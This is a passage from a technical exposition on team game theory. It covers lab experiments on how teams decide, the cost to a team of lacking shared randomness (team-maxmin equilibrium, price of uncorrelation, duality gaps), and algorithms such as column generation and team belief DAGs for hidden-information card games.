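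Second movers fought much more often under unanimity than under majority rule in all four versions. Members of weak first-moving teams voted to escalate less often under unanimity, presumably because a single vote could commit the team. But in the second and third versions, these teams escalated at least about twice as often as under majority rule, because one vote was enough. If each of five members votes to escalate only 7% of the time, at least one does so about 30% of the time. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that unanimity made weak teams more restrained is therefore true only of the members' votes.

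In the second version, unanimity teams fought 92% of the time, so a weak team lost about 18 on average by escalating and 4 by conceding. Weak unanimity teams still escalated 32% of the time.

A team equilibrium model with one adjustable number, which sets how strongly members respond to payoffs, accounted for 76% of the variation in the 24 observed frequencies, compared with 12% for the standard prediction. It correctly predicted whether behaviour would lie above or below the standard prediction in 21 of the 24 cases. In 12 of those 21, the model predicts the same direction whatever value the number takes, so fitting the number cannot explain its success there. The model still missed by more than 20 percentage points in three cases. In one, it predicted that unanimity teams would fight 83% of the time, but they fought 55% of the time.

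Kim and colleagues estimate that teams responded to differences in payoffs about 45 to 50% more strongly than individuals. This did not bring their play closer to the standard prediction, because their opponents were not following it either.

### Teams that talk before they act

Most real teams discuss a decision before they make it. Psychologists usually found groups less cooperative than individuals in prisoner's dilemmas and attributed this to greater fear and greed. Economists found that the difference can reverse with experience. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Kagel and McGee (2016) had participants play matches with a known number of rounds. Two-person teams at first cooperated significantly less than individuals but soon cooperated more. The teams expected their opponents to defect near the end of a match, and they typically began defecting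 one round earlier from one match to the next.

In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2022) used matches with no fixed last round. After each round, the match had a 90% chance of continuing. Each player, whether alone or on a team, earned 105 points if both sides cooperated, 75 if both defected, 175 if only their own side defected, and 5 if only the other side defected.

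An average match lasts ten rounds, so two sides that always cooperate expect 1,050 points each. A side that defects in the first round, against an opponent who then defects for good, expects $175 + 0.9 \times 750 = 850$. Cooperation is therefore sustainable, but trying it is risky, because cooperating in the first round against an opponent who always defects earns 70 points less than defecting. A side choosing between always defecting and cooperating until the other side defects expects more points from the second strategy if it thinks the chance of meeting an opponent who also uses that strategy is above 26%.

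Cooper and Kagel compared 58 two-person teams, whose members could exchange messages, with 104 individuals. In the first match, both sides cooperated in the opening round 10.3% of the time for teams and 19.2% for individuals. By the last comparable match, these rates had risen to 55.2% for teams and 36.5% for individuals.

Outcomes also changed less often between teams than between individuals. Play switched between mutual cooperation, mutual defection and one side cooperating while the other defected 0.85 times per match for teams and 1.43 times for individuals. When both sides cooperated in the first round, every pair of teams did so again in the second, while 8.9% of the pairs of individuals did not. Teams were also slower to move out of mutual defection.

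The messages show why. When teammates disagreed about whether to change what they were doing, the team made no change 87% of the time. Early on, many teams defected because they feared that their opponents would. After long discussions, some began to cooperate for a few rounds, hoping the other side would follow, which they called "leading by example". Few teams worked out a complete plan in the game theorist's sense. The rest agreed on the first few moves and improvised after that.

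To test whether discussion caused the difference, Cooper and Kagel gave each decision-maker a partner who shared the payoff but had no say. These pairs behaved much like individuals, so having a teammate to earn for is not enough, and the difference seems to come from deciding together. The difference also depends on opponents being unable to talk to each other. In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents talk freely in matches with a fixed end, and both teams and individuals cooperated in 95 to 100% of opening rounds.

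Discussion may also restrain teams in contests. In the previous section's experiments, members chose their own contributions, and groups spent far more than individuals. But Zeidel cites a contest experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang in which individuals overspent, and teams that agreed on a single bid offered 25% less than individuals did.

### Treating a firm or a state as one player

Models of markets and wars usually treat each firm or state as a single player. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, criticised this assumption on the grounds that governments consist of organisations and people with their own procedures and leanings. Market experiments have tested the assumption more directly.

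In Bornstein and Gneezy (2002), *Price Competition Between Teams*, two teams of three competed to sell at the lower price. Each member named a price without consulting the others, and the team with the lower total won and received that total. The losers received nothing, and tied teams each received half their total. In one treatment, members of the winning team split the money equally. In the other, each member received the price they had named. In both treatments, the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name the lowest possible price, but prices fell to that level much faster when members split the money.

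Suppose each member of a three-person team asks for a price of 10, and one lowers theirs by 3 to help the team win. If members keep their own price, that member bears the whole loss of 3. If they split the total, each member loses 1. Members who keep their own price would therefore rather have a teammate lower theirs.

*Repeated Price Competition Between Individuals and Between Teams* (Bornstein, Kugler and colleagues, 2008) compared sides of one, two and three players. Prices were higher when individuals competed than when teams did. Over time, prices rose when each team member earned the price they had set and fell when members split the team's profit. Neither pattern would appear in a model that treats each firm as a single player.

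Competition in quantities gave a different result. In *Cournot Competition between Teams*, Raab and Schipper (2004) had 168 participants compete in three-firm markets for 40 rounds. Some firms were single people. Others were teams of three, whose members each chose part of the firm's output and split the profit either equally or in proportion to what they produced. Raab and Schipper set the costs so that a market's equilibrium output was always 2,245.5 units. Average output stayed close to this figure whichever kind of firm competed, though it was slightly higher in markets where teams split profits equally.

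Treating a team as a single player may work better in quantity competition because individuals already play close to equilibrium there, so a team's internal arrangements have less room to change the outcome. In the price experiments, individuals kept prices well above the competitive level, and how teams paid their members affected how quickly prices fell. This explanation is a conjecture, since no experiment here varied only the type of market.

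In the crisis experiment, the evidence against the shortcut is the gap between majority and unanimity teams, which had the same payoffs and information. The poor fit of the standard prediction is not evidence against it, because the prediction failed just as badly for individuals. Because the voting rule made a difference, a model of a cabinet or board should specify how the group votes and what happens if it cannot agree. An opponent needs to know this too, since bluffing is riskier against a team that any one member can commit to a fight. Kim and colleagues did not test the opposite rule, under which a team fights only if every member agrees, but their theory implies that teams would fight less readily under it.

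## What a team loses when its members cannot coordinate their choices

Voting and discussion both end with the whole team taking one action. In many teams, however, members act in different places at the same time, so each must choose alone. This does no harm if they have identical aims, have agreed on a plan, and don't need to be unpredictable. It becomes a problem when the team must be unpredictable, because teammates who randomise separately cannot coordinate their random choices.

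### A matching game

Two teammates and an opponent each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if its members match and the opponent picks the other number, and 0 otherwise. The opponent tries to minimize the team's average score. We assume that the opponent may know the team's plan, including any probabilities in it, but not the result of a random draw. A fixed plan then scores 0. For example, if both teammates always pick 0, the opponent also picks 0.

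Suppose both teammates can see a coin toss that the opponent cannot. They pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails, so they always match. Any guess the opponent makes is wrong half the time, so the team averages 1/2. No plan guarantees more, because an opponent who guesses by tossing a separate coin is right half the time whenever the teammates match.

Now suppose each teammate has to randomise alone, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which they pick 1. The team scores with probability $pq$ if the opponent guesses 0 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if the opponent guesses 1. The opponent chooses the guess with the smaller probability. Multiplying the two gives

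$$pq\,(1-p)(1-q) = p(1-p) \cdot q(1-q) \le \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16},$$

so they cannot both be larger than 1/4. The team can therefore guarantee at most 1/4, which it gets if each teammate tosses a coin. They then fail to match half the time, and the opponent guesses half of the matches correctly.

Any source of randomness can replace the shared coin if both teammates see it and the opponent does not. Teammates who meet beforehand could toss the coin then and remember the results, but they would need a separate toss for every round, and an opponent who learned the results could hold them to 0. Separate randomising is therefore a good model of teams that can agree on probabilities but cannot bring a shared secret into play. Schulman and Vazirani give an example from a model of evolution in which a species is a team, its genes are the players, and the variants of each gene are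 that player's actions. The frequencies of the variants are independent across genes, so the model has no equivalent of a shared coin.

### The best plan without a shared coin

Consider a team of $k$ members who all receive the same payoff $u$, and an opponent who receives the opposite. Let $x_i$ be the probabilities that member $i$ assigns to their actions and $y$ those of the opponent. In the terms of von Stengel and Koller, a team-maxmin strategy is a combination $\bar x = (\bar x_1, \dots, \bar x_k)$ that achieves

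$$V = \max_{x_1, \dots, x_k} \; \min_y \; u(x_1, \dots, x_k, y).$$

$V$ is the highest average payoff that the team can guarantee when its members randomise separately. A team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the team plays a team-maxmin strategy.

If the members share a source of randomness, they can instead choose a probability for each joint action. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, call the result a correlated team-maxmin equilibrium. Such a team is effectively one player with many actions, so the minimax theorem applies and a linear program finds the solution. Without shared randomness, the best plan is much harder to compute. In the matching game, the team's value is 1/2 with shared randomness and 1/4 without it. In games with several turns, teammates may also learn different things as play goes on, a difficulty that Carminati, Zhang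 and colleagues (2026) address in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*.

A team-maxmin strategy is not obviously part of a Nash equilibrium. Its definition considers only how the opponent replies to the team, but in an equilibrium the opponent's strategy must also leave no team member with a reason to switch. In the matching game, if both teammates toss coins, either guess holds the team to 1/4, so the opponent has no preference. But if the opponent guessed 0 more often than 1, each teammate would do better by always picking 1. The teammates have no reason to switch only if the opponent also tosses a coin.

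Iimura shows that the opponent always has such a strategy, using an auxiliary game built from the payoffs when one member at a time changes strategy. Let $v_i(x_i, y)$ be the team's payoff if member $i$ plays $x_i$, the other members keep to $\bar x$, and the opponent plays $y$. In the auxiliary game, one player chooses all of $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and receives the sum $v_1 + \dots + v_k$, while the opponent tries to minimize it. Each term depends on only one member's choice, so the sum contains no products such as $pq$ and the minimax theorem applies.

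The next step is to show that nothing guarantees more than $\bar x$ in the auxiliary game. If everyone plays $\bar x$, every term is at least $V$, so the sum is at least $kV$. Suppose that some other combination $\hat x$ guaranteed $kV + d$, with $d$ positive. In the original game, let each member play $\hat x_i$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and $\bar x_i$ otherwise. Usually no member switches to $\hat x_i$, and occasionally one does. The probability that two or more switch at once is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Whatever the opponent does, the team therefore averages at least

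$$(1 - k\varepsilon)V + \varepsilon(kV + d) - C\varepsilon^2 = V + \varepsilon d - C\varepsilon^2$$

for some constant $C$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this is more than $V$, which is impossible because $V$ is the most that the team can guarantee.

So $\bar x$ is an optimal strategy in the auxiliary game. Let $\bar y$ be an optimal strategy for the opponent in that game. Since $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ form an equilibrium there, no member of the original team can gain by switching alone. If all the members play $\bar x$, the sum is $k$ times the team's payoff, so the opponent cannot gain by switching either. The pair $(\bar x, \bar y)$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

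Von Stengel and Koller proved the result for finite games using linear programming duality. Iimura uses a more general minimax theorem, so his proof also covers members who choose from a continuous range, such as prices or quantities. The payoff must then be concave in each member's own choice and convex in the opponent's, and some continuity conditions must hold.

No Nash equilibrium gives the team more than $V$. In any equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, the opponent's strategy $y^*$ is a best reply to $x^*$, so the team receives exactly what $x^*$ guarantees, which is at most $V$ by definition.

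The equilibrium only rules out gains from one player switching alone. When the opponent in the matching game tosses a coin, the teammates could double their average payoff to 1/2 by both picking 0. They can't reliably keep this gain, because an opponent who expected it would guess 0. If we treat the team as a single player, as in the N-coalition game, but still ban shared randomness, the matching game has no equilibrium. An equilibrium in a zero-sum game requires the team's payoff to be the same whichever side commits first, but here the team would get 1/4 if it committed first and 1/2 if the opponent did.

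### How large the loss can be

Teammates who choose their probabilities together avoid another Nash equilibrium of the matching game, in which both teammates pick 0 and the opponent guesses 0. The team then scores nothing, and neither teammate can raise the score by switching alone, because that breaks the match. The team scores 1/4 in the team-maxmin equilibrium, and as Basilico and colleagues point out, the ratio of 1/4 to 0 is infinite. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can therefore be arbitrarily worse for a team than the team-maxmin equilibrium, even with two teammates with two actions each.

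The price of uncorrelation is the ratio of the correlated value to the team-maxmin value. It is 2 in the matching game but can be much larger. Suppose $k$ radio operators can each tune to one of $m$ channels, and an opponent jams all but one channel. The team scores 1 if every operator is on the open channel and 0 otherwise.

With shared randomness, the operators all tune to the same randomly chosen channel and succeed with probability $1/m$. If they randomise separately, they can do no better than for each to choose every channel with probability $1/m$, which succeeds with probability $1/m^k$. The probability that all $k$ operators tune to a particular channel is at most the $k$-th power of their average probability of choosing it, because a geometric mean cannot exceed the ordinary average. These averages add up to 1 over all the channels, so at least one is $1/m$ or less. The opponent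 can leave that channel open, which limits the operators' chance of success to $1/m^k$.

| Operators | Channels | Success with shared randomness | Success with separate randomising | Price of uncorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/10,000 | 1,000 |

The price is $m^{k-1}$ in this game. Basilico and colleagues write it as $m^{n-2}$ because they count the opponent among the $n$ players. They also prove that no game with $n$ players and $m$ actions each has a higher price, provided no payoff to the team is negative. That condition matters because adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio without changing anyone's best strategy. Adding 1 to every payoff in the matching game, for example, changes the values to 3/2 and 5/4 and the ratio from 2 to 1.2.

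The same loss weakens threats in repeated games. Players who agree to punish anyone who cheats become a team against the cheat, and they may be unable to punish as severely if they cannot coordinate their random choices. Guards who protect the same targets face a similar problem. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) connects the price of uncorrelation with the "price of miscoordination", which Jiang and colleagues introduced for security games in which several defenders control different resources.

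### Turning a shared plan into separate ones

To prove the upper limit, Basilico and colleagues give a simple method for converting any correlated plan into separate strategies:

1. One member takes each action as often as that member would under the correlated plan.
2. Every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions that they sometimes take under the correlated plan.

Suppose a joint action has probability $P$ in the correlated plan. The first member takes their part in it with probability at least $P$, and each of the other $k-1$ members does so with probability at least $1/m$, so the joint action occurs with probability at least $P/m^{k-1}$. Other combinations of actions will also occur, but none gives the team a negative payoff. If the correlated plan guaranteed $v$, the separate strategies guarantee at least $v/m^{k-1}$.

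For example, in a variant of the matching game, the team scores 1 for matching on 0 and 2 for matching on 1, again only if the opponent guessed the other number. The best correlated plan is to match on 0 with probability 2/3 and on 1 with probability 1/3, which guarantees an average of 2/3. After the conversion, the first member picks 0 with probability 2/3 and the second tosses a fair coin. They match on 0 with probability 1/3 and on 1 with probability 1/6, so they average 1/3, half the correlated value, whatever the opponent guesses.

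The best separate strategies do slightly better. Each member picks 0 with probability $2 - \sqrt2$, or about 0.586, and the team averages $6 - 4\sqrt2$, or about 0.343. Basilico and colleagues obtained this game by correcting the signs of the payoffs in an example from an earlier paper. It illustrates von Stengel and Koller's observation that team-maxmin probabilities can be irrational. By contrast, the value of a two-player zero-sum game with whole-number payoffs is always rational, because it can be found with a linear program. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a game of two against one whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

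Schulman and Vazirani show that teammates can ruin a correlated plan if each separately copies their own frequencies from it. Suppose two teammates should take a rare action together 1% of the time and a common action together the other 99%. If each takes the rare action 1% of the time separately, they take it together only once in 10,000 rounds on average. A plan whose success depended on taking the rare action together would lose almost all its value.

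Their remedy bases each member's probabilities on the $k$-th roots of these frequencies, which raises the rare ones. The square root of 1% is 10%, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives about 7.1%. If each teammate takes the rare action at least that often, they take it together at least 0.5% of the time. For the common action, the same calculation gives about 70.4% for each teammate and 49.5% for both together. Each teammate's two minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, so the teammates can assign the rest as they like. Each joint action keeps at least half of its original probability, and in general at least $m^{1-k}$ of it. Basilico and colleagues' method gives the same guarantee, but treats one member differently from the others.

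These limits describe the worst case. Basilico and colleagues also measured the price of uncorrelation in random games with payoffs between 0 and 1, with 100 games of each size. With two teammates, the average price settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. It rose with team size but was still close to 1 with four teammates. These figures may slightly overstate the loss, because in larger games the solver found only approximate team-maxmin strategies. However, random payoffs rarely make success depend entirely on matching, so they are a mild test. In games based on price competition between firms, shared randomness seemed to become more important as the number of possible prices grew.

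### Two teams against each other

When both sides are teams, a lack of coordination may hurt either one. Schulman and Vazirani study zero-sum games between two teams of $k$ players, A and B, whose members must randomise separately.

When teammates cannot coordinate their choices, the result can depend on which team commits to its probabilities first. The minimax theorem, which would make the order irrelevant, assumes that a player can mix any two strategies, for example by tossing a coin to choose between them. Teammates who act separately can all pick 0 or all pick 1, but they need a shared coin to do each half the time. Their set of possible strategies is therefore not convex.

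The team that commits second has no such difficulty. Once the first team's probabilities are fixed, at least one joint action is a best reply, and the second team can play it without any randomising. The lack of a shared coin therefore only hurts the team that commits first. Schulman and Vazirani define the duality gap as the difference that this makes. If $T(p,q)$ is the average payoff to team B when team A uses separate probabilities $p$ and team B uses $q$, the gap is

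$$\min_p \max_q T(p,q) \;-\; \max_q \min_p T(p,q).$$

They scale the payoffs to lie between $-1$ and 1, so the gap can never be more than 2.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Extending the game to two teams, A and B, shows how much a team can lose when its members cannot coordinate. Every player picks 0 or 1. If both teams are unanimous, A wins if the teams chose the same number and B wins if they chose different ones. If only one team is unanimous, it wins. If neither is, the game is a tie. A win is worth 1, a loss $-1$ and a tie 0.

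With a shared coin, each team can make sure of averaging at least 0 by being unanimous on a random number. Without one, suppose A commits first. If B replies with all 0s, A wins only if all its members pick 0. If B replies with all 1s, A wins only if all its members pick 1. By the argument about the radio channels, at least one of these events has a probability of $2^{-k}$ or less, and B chooses its reply accordingly. A's best plan is for each member to toss a coin. A then wins with probability $2^{-k}$ and loses otherwise, so B averages

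$$(1 - 2^{-k}) - 2^{-k} = 1 - 2^{1-k}.$$

If B commits first, A averages the same amount, so the gap is $2(1 - 2^{1-k})$.

| Players per team | Chance that the team committing first wins | Average payoff of the other team | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 15/16 | 15/8 |

With one player per team, this is ordinary matching pennies and the minimax theorem holds, but with five players per team, which team commits first almost completely determines the outcome.

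No game with two actions per player has a larger gap. Let $V$ now be the value of the game to B when both teams have shared randomness. If A converts its best correlated plan into separate strategies by the method of roots, each joint action keeps at least a share $s = 2^{1-k}$ of its probability. At worst, A loses 1 whenever it departs from the correlated plan, so B averages at most $sV + (1-s)$. A therefore loses at most $(1-s)(1-V)$ by converting. Similarly, B loses at most $(1-s)(1+V)$ from a lack of coordination. The two losses add up to at most $2(1-s)$ for any $V$.

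If each player has $m > 2$ actions, the gap cannot exceed $2(1 - m^{1-k})$, and it comes close to 2 in some games with large teams. Schulman and Vazirani prove this with a large version of rock-paper-scissors. They choose a random list of joint actions and a table that determines which beats which. A team whose members randomise separately can give only a few entries on the list a probability much above $m^{-k}$. Paul Erdős had proved that in some tables, for any small group of entries, some other entry beats them all. The second team plays that entry and almost always wins.

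Players may also publicly commit to their probabilities one at a time, in an order that mixes the two teams. In the extended matching pennies game, if two members of A commit before anyone on B, then B can secure at least 1/2 whatever the order of the remaining players. By the inequality from the opening example, there is at least one number, 0 or 1, that both members of A pick with a probability of at most 1/4, and B's members all choose that number.

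### When a shared coin is worthless

Coordination helps a team only if the effect of one member's choice depends on what the others choose. If the team's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one member and the opponent, the average payoff depends only on how often each member takes each action. The members then do just as well by choosing independently with the same frequencies.

Maddila and colleagues apply this fact to the opposing side in their model, where a team faces several adversaries. Each adversary's payoff depends only on its own actions and the team's, as when poachers hunt in the same reserve without affecting each other. Treating the adversaries as one coordinated opponent whose payoff is the sum of theirs therefore doesn't change what they can earn. In an example with two defenders and two locations, the payoffs also happen to be sums over the defenders, so a shared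 coin wouldn't help them either.

A shared coin also doesn't help a team if the order in which the teams commit to their strategies already makes no difference. Suppose the members' separate strategies form an equilibrium between two teams. No joint action by one team does better against the other's strategy, so no random mixture of joint actions does better either. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) includes this result for teams uncertain about the state of the world. Randomness unrelated to the state helps neither team, but a team benefits from a shared signal that depends on the state because the signal carries information.

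Large teams might seem to need shared randomness less, since no single member matters much. Schulman and Vazirani have a game in which this is partly true. Let $a$ be the fraction of team A that picks 1, minus one half, and let $b$ be the same for team B. Apart from a constant factor, B's payoff is

$$2b^2 - 3ab - 2a^2.$$

Each team gains by being more lopsided. A also gains if both teams lean the same way, and B gains if they lean in opposite ways. As the teams grow, the order of any two players who commit one after the other matters less, and with this scaling, swapping them changes the value by less than $7/(4k)$.

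The gap between the teams does not disappear, however. If the members of a very large team A randomise separately, their choices average out and $a$ is almost fixed. Team B can then lean as far as possible the other way and get

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac32 |a| - 2a^2,$$

which is at least 1/2 for any $a$ between $-1/2$ and 1/2. If B commits first, A can get 1/2 in the same way. With a shared coin, A's members could instead all pick 0 or all pick 1 with equal probability, and B would average $2b^2 - \tfrac12$, which is never positive. Separate coins cancel out in a crowd, but a shared coin moves the whole crowd at once.

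Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2022) conclude in *Nash Equilibria for Exchangeable Team against Team Games* that large teams do not need common randomness, although small ones do. They study teams of interchangeable members whose costs depend on their own actions and on the distribution of actions in each team. For infinitely large teams, they report an equilibrium in which all members of a team randomise independently, using the same probabilities. The same strategies are approximately an equilibrium for large finite teams.

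Their argument relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. In an infinitely large team, any plan that treats the members interchangeably is a mixture of plans in which they randomise separately. Against a fixed opposing strategy, at least one plan in the mixture does as well as the mixture itself, so a team can always reply equally well without a shared coin. But an equilibrium also requires that the other team has no better reply, and dropping the mixture may give it one. In Schulman and Vazirani's game, no fixed pair of $a$ and $b$ is an equilibrium, because one team can always do better by changing its choice. The conclusion about large teams therefore cannot hold for every game in which only the distribution of actions matters.

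## Games played in turns with hidden information

In the matching game, the teammates needed a shared coin because they had to move at the same time. Partners in a card game take turns, but each sees cards that the other does not. They can describe their hands to each other through public signals, such as bids in bridge, but their opponents see those signals too.

### A game with one card

A dealer gives North a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and only North looks at it. North calls "red" or "black" aloud, truthfully or not. North's partner South and their opponent East each write down a guess at the colour, without seeing the other's. North and South win 1 if South is right and East is wrong, and lose 1 otherwise. Carminati and colleagues use this game, without the card and the names, as their main example.

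Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, which starts with the deal and splits at every move. This one has 15 positions where a card is dealt or a player moves, and 16 endings. An information set is a group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart, so the player has to act in the same way at all of them. North has two information sets, one for each colour, with a single position in each. South also has two, one for each call, but each holds two positions because South doesn't know whether the call matches the card. East's two information sets hold four positions each, because East has seen neither the card nor South's guess.

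If North always tells the truth, South is always right, but East is too, so North and South always lose. If North calls at random, South learns nothing. The partners need a message that South can read and East cannot.

### Talking throughout, beforehand or not at all

What the team can achieve depends on when its members can communicate in private. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares three cases.

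If the partners can communicate throughout the game, North secretly tells South the colour and calls at random. South is always right and East is right half the time, so the team wins half the time and averages 0.

If North and South can communicate only before the game, they toss a coin before the deal. On heads, North calls the true colour and South repeats it. On tails, North calls the wrong colour and South guesses the opposite. South is again always right. East does not know how the coin landed and so learns nothing from the call, and the team still averages 0.

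If the teammates cannot communicate, they have to randomise separately. Suppose that after a certain call the card is red with probability $q$, and South guesses red with probability $r$. The team wins with probability $qr$ if East guesses black and $(1-q)(1-r)$ if East guesses red. As in the matching game, these probabilities cannot both be more than 1/4. The team therefore wins at most a quarter of the time and averages $-1/2$.

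In the card game, agreeing on a code beforehand works as well as talking throughout, because North's public call can give South all the necessary information. Another of Celli and Gatti's examples has no such call. An opponent secretly picks one of ten doors, and a spy on the team sees which. The spy's two teammates must then both name that door without hearing each other.

| Chance that the team wins | Communication throughout | Before play only | None |
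|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ten doors | 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 |

If the teammates can't communicate during play, the spy is useless, and the other two are in the same position as the two radio operators with ten channels in the previous section.

Celli and Gatti give an equilibrium for each case. The one for coordination before play is the team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device, often shortened to TMECor. A joint plan $\pi$ fixes an action for every information set of every team member. The team chooses a probability $\sigma(\pi)$ for each joint plan to achieve

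$$\max_{\sigma} \min_{y} \sum_{\pi} \sigma(\pi)\, u(\pi, y),$$

where $y$ is the opponent's strategy and $u$ is the team's average payoff. Before the game, the teammates draw one plan from these probabilities, and each carries out their own part. This extends the correlated team-maxmin equilibrium of one-shot games to games played in turns.

The differences between the three cases can be very large. In the worst examples Celli and Gatti constructed for games with $L$ endings, talking throughout was worth $L/2$ times as much as no communication and $\sqrt{L}$ times as much as coordination before play. For a game with 2,048 endings, the second ratio is about 45. They also measured the ratios in randomly generated games with payoffs between 0 and 1, which are a mild test, as in one-shot games. With two teammates and one opponent, talking throughout was worth on average less than twice as much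 as coordination before play, even in games with 2,048 endings. The gap grew as players had less information about earlier moves.

### A player who forgets

North and South can be treated as a single person, the coordinator, who makes every decision for both. If the partners can communicate throughout, the coordinator knows the colour when North calls and still knows it when South guesses, so the team is an ordinary player with a perfect memory. If both teams are like this, a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the game tree finds an equilibrium.

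If the partners can only coordinate before play, the coordinator sees the card when acting for North but has forgotten its colour when choosing South's guess. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Conversely, any player with imperfect recall can be replaced by a team in which a different member handles each information set.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with a perfect memory can do just as well by making a fresh random choice at each decision as by drawing a complete plan at random in advance. A forgetful coordinator can do worse with separate choices. In the card game, the team averages 0 if it draws one of the two codes in advance, but at most $-1/2$ if it randomises separately at North's turn and South's turn. A team therefore acts like a forgetful player who can draw a complete plan if it coordinates before play, and like one who must randomise separately at each decision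 if it has no communication.

Finding the best plan for a forgetful player is hard, even if the opponent's behaviour is fixed and known. Celli and Gatti show this with a game based on a logical formula. One clause of the formula, such as "$x$ or not $y$", is drawn at random and shown to the first teammate, who names one of its variables. The second teammate hears only the variable and answers "true" or "false". The team wins if the answer makes the clause true. The second teammate must give the same answer about $x$ whichever clause was drawn, so the team can win every time only if one assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Finding the best joint plan is therefore NP-hard. If the teammates could talk throughout, the problem would be trivial, because the second would know the clause.

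Zhang, Farina and Sandholm's *Team Belief DAG* (2022) shows how the difficulty of finding a game's value changes when a team's opponent is also a team. Against a single player with perfect memory, the problem is NP-complete whether or not teammates coordinate before play. It is harder in both cases when two teams play each other. With coordination, a computer could find the value quickly if it could instantly decide whether any logical formula can be made true. Without coordination, even that ability would probably not be enough.

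### Adding joint plans one at a time

The linear program for coordination before play has one variable for each joint plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. When Celli and Gatti listed all the plans in random games only six moves deep, the computation failed to finish within an hour and used at least 20 GB of memory. But they also proved that the team never needs to mix many plans. Some equilibrium uses no more plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. Their algorithm therefore builds a short list of useful plans, a method known as column generation:

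1. Assume that the opponent chooses at random, and find the team's best joint plan against that.
2. Solve the game with the team restricted to mixing the plans on the list. This is a small linear program, which also gives the opponent's best strategy against the list.
3. Search all joint plans for the best one against that strategy.
4. If the plan is already on the list, stop. Otherwise, add it and go back to step 2.

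The algorithm stops only when no plan, listed or not, does better against the opponent's strategy than the current mixture, so the result is an equilibrium. Step 3 is the NP-hard part, and Celli and Gatti solve it with an integer program.

North and South have four plans each, so the card game has 16 joint plans. When East plays at random, one best plan is for North to tell the truth and South to repeat the call. If this is the only plan on the list, East copies the call and always wins. The best reply to a copying East is the reversed code, in which North lies and South guesses the opposite of the call. With both plans on the list, the linear program gives each a probability of 1/2. None of the other 14 plans does better, so the algorithm stops.

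In Celli and Gatti's hour-long runs, this algorithm solved games with more than 2,000 endings. For teams that could talk throughout the game, their method handled more than 16,000. For teams that could not communicate at all, computing times were long and varied widely between games of the same size. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) improved on column generation for two teammates against a third player, with strategies meant to be simple enough for the teammates to understand.

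### The team belief DAG

Zhang and colleagues instead gave the coordinator a perfect memory by withholding anything it would later have to forget. In the version for poker with two colluding players, the coordinator sees the bets but not the private cards. Before a teammate's turn, the coordinator issues a prescription, an instruction for every hand the teammate might hold, such as "bet with a king, fold anything else". The teammate follows the part that applies. If the teammate bets, the coordinator knows the hand is a king.

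The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because the teammates can draw the coordinator's complete plan before the game and each work out on their own what the coordinator would say.

The coordinator's belief is the set of positions that the game could be in, given what the teammates know in common. The algorithm builds a diagram of all the beliefs that can arise:

1. Start with a belief that contains only the opening position.
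2. For each belief, list every possible prescription, and work out which positions could follow it.
3. Split these positions into groups that all the teammates will be able to tell apart for the rest of the game. Each group is a new belief.
4. If two routes lead to the same belief, join them.

In the card game, the coordinator at first believes the card could be either colour and can give North one of four prescriptions: tell the truth, lie, always call red or always call black. A call of "red" shows that the card is red if the prescription was "tell the truth", but leaves both colours possible if it was "always call red". The coordinator then prescribes South's guess. The best strategy mixes "tell the truth" and "lie" evenly. East doesn't know which prescription was drawn, but North and South do, so they share the coordinator's belief.

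Step 4 turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which branches can rejoin but never loop. Joining branches is safe because how the game can continue depends only on which positions the coordinator believes are possible, not on how the coordinator reached that belief. It also saves a lot of space. For a small poker game with 15 cards, Carminati and colleagues found that the tree of beliefs for both sides had 1.8 billion positions, while the team's DAG had 3.5 million connections.

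Since the coordinator now forgets nothing, standard methods for two-player zero-sum games apply. Zhang and colleagues use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which both sides play each other repeatedly and shift towards actions that would have done better in earlier games. The two sides' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

The size of the DAG depends mainly on how much each teammate knows that the others don't. Carminati and colleagues measure this with $k$. In simple poker games, $k$ is the number of hands each teammate could hold, added up over the team. If a game has $H$ positions and at most $b$ actions at each decision, the DAG has at most $H(b+1)^{k+1}$ connections. If the players remember their own actions, the factor that grows with $k$ can be reduced to $3^k$, which is 81 for $k = 4$ but about 282 billion for $k = 24$.

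The table compares the two methods for a team of two against one player. The times include problem setup, and the solutions are accurate to within 1/10,000 of the range of payoffs. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one private card and there is one round of betting. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round. In liar's dice, players make claims about hidden dice.

| Game | Positions | $k$ | Team belief DAG | Column generation |
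|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
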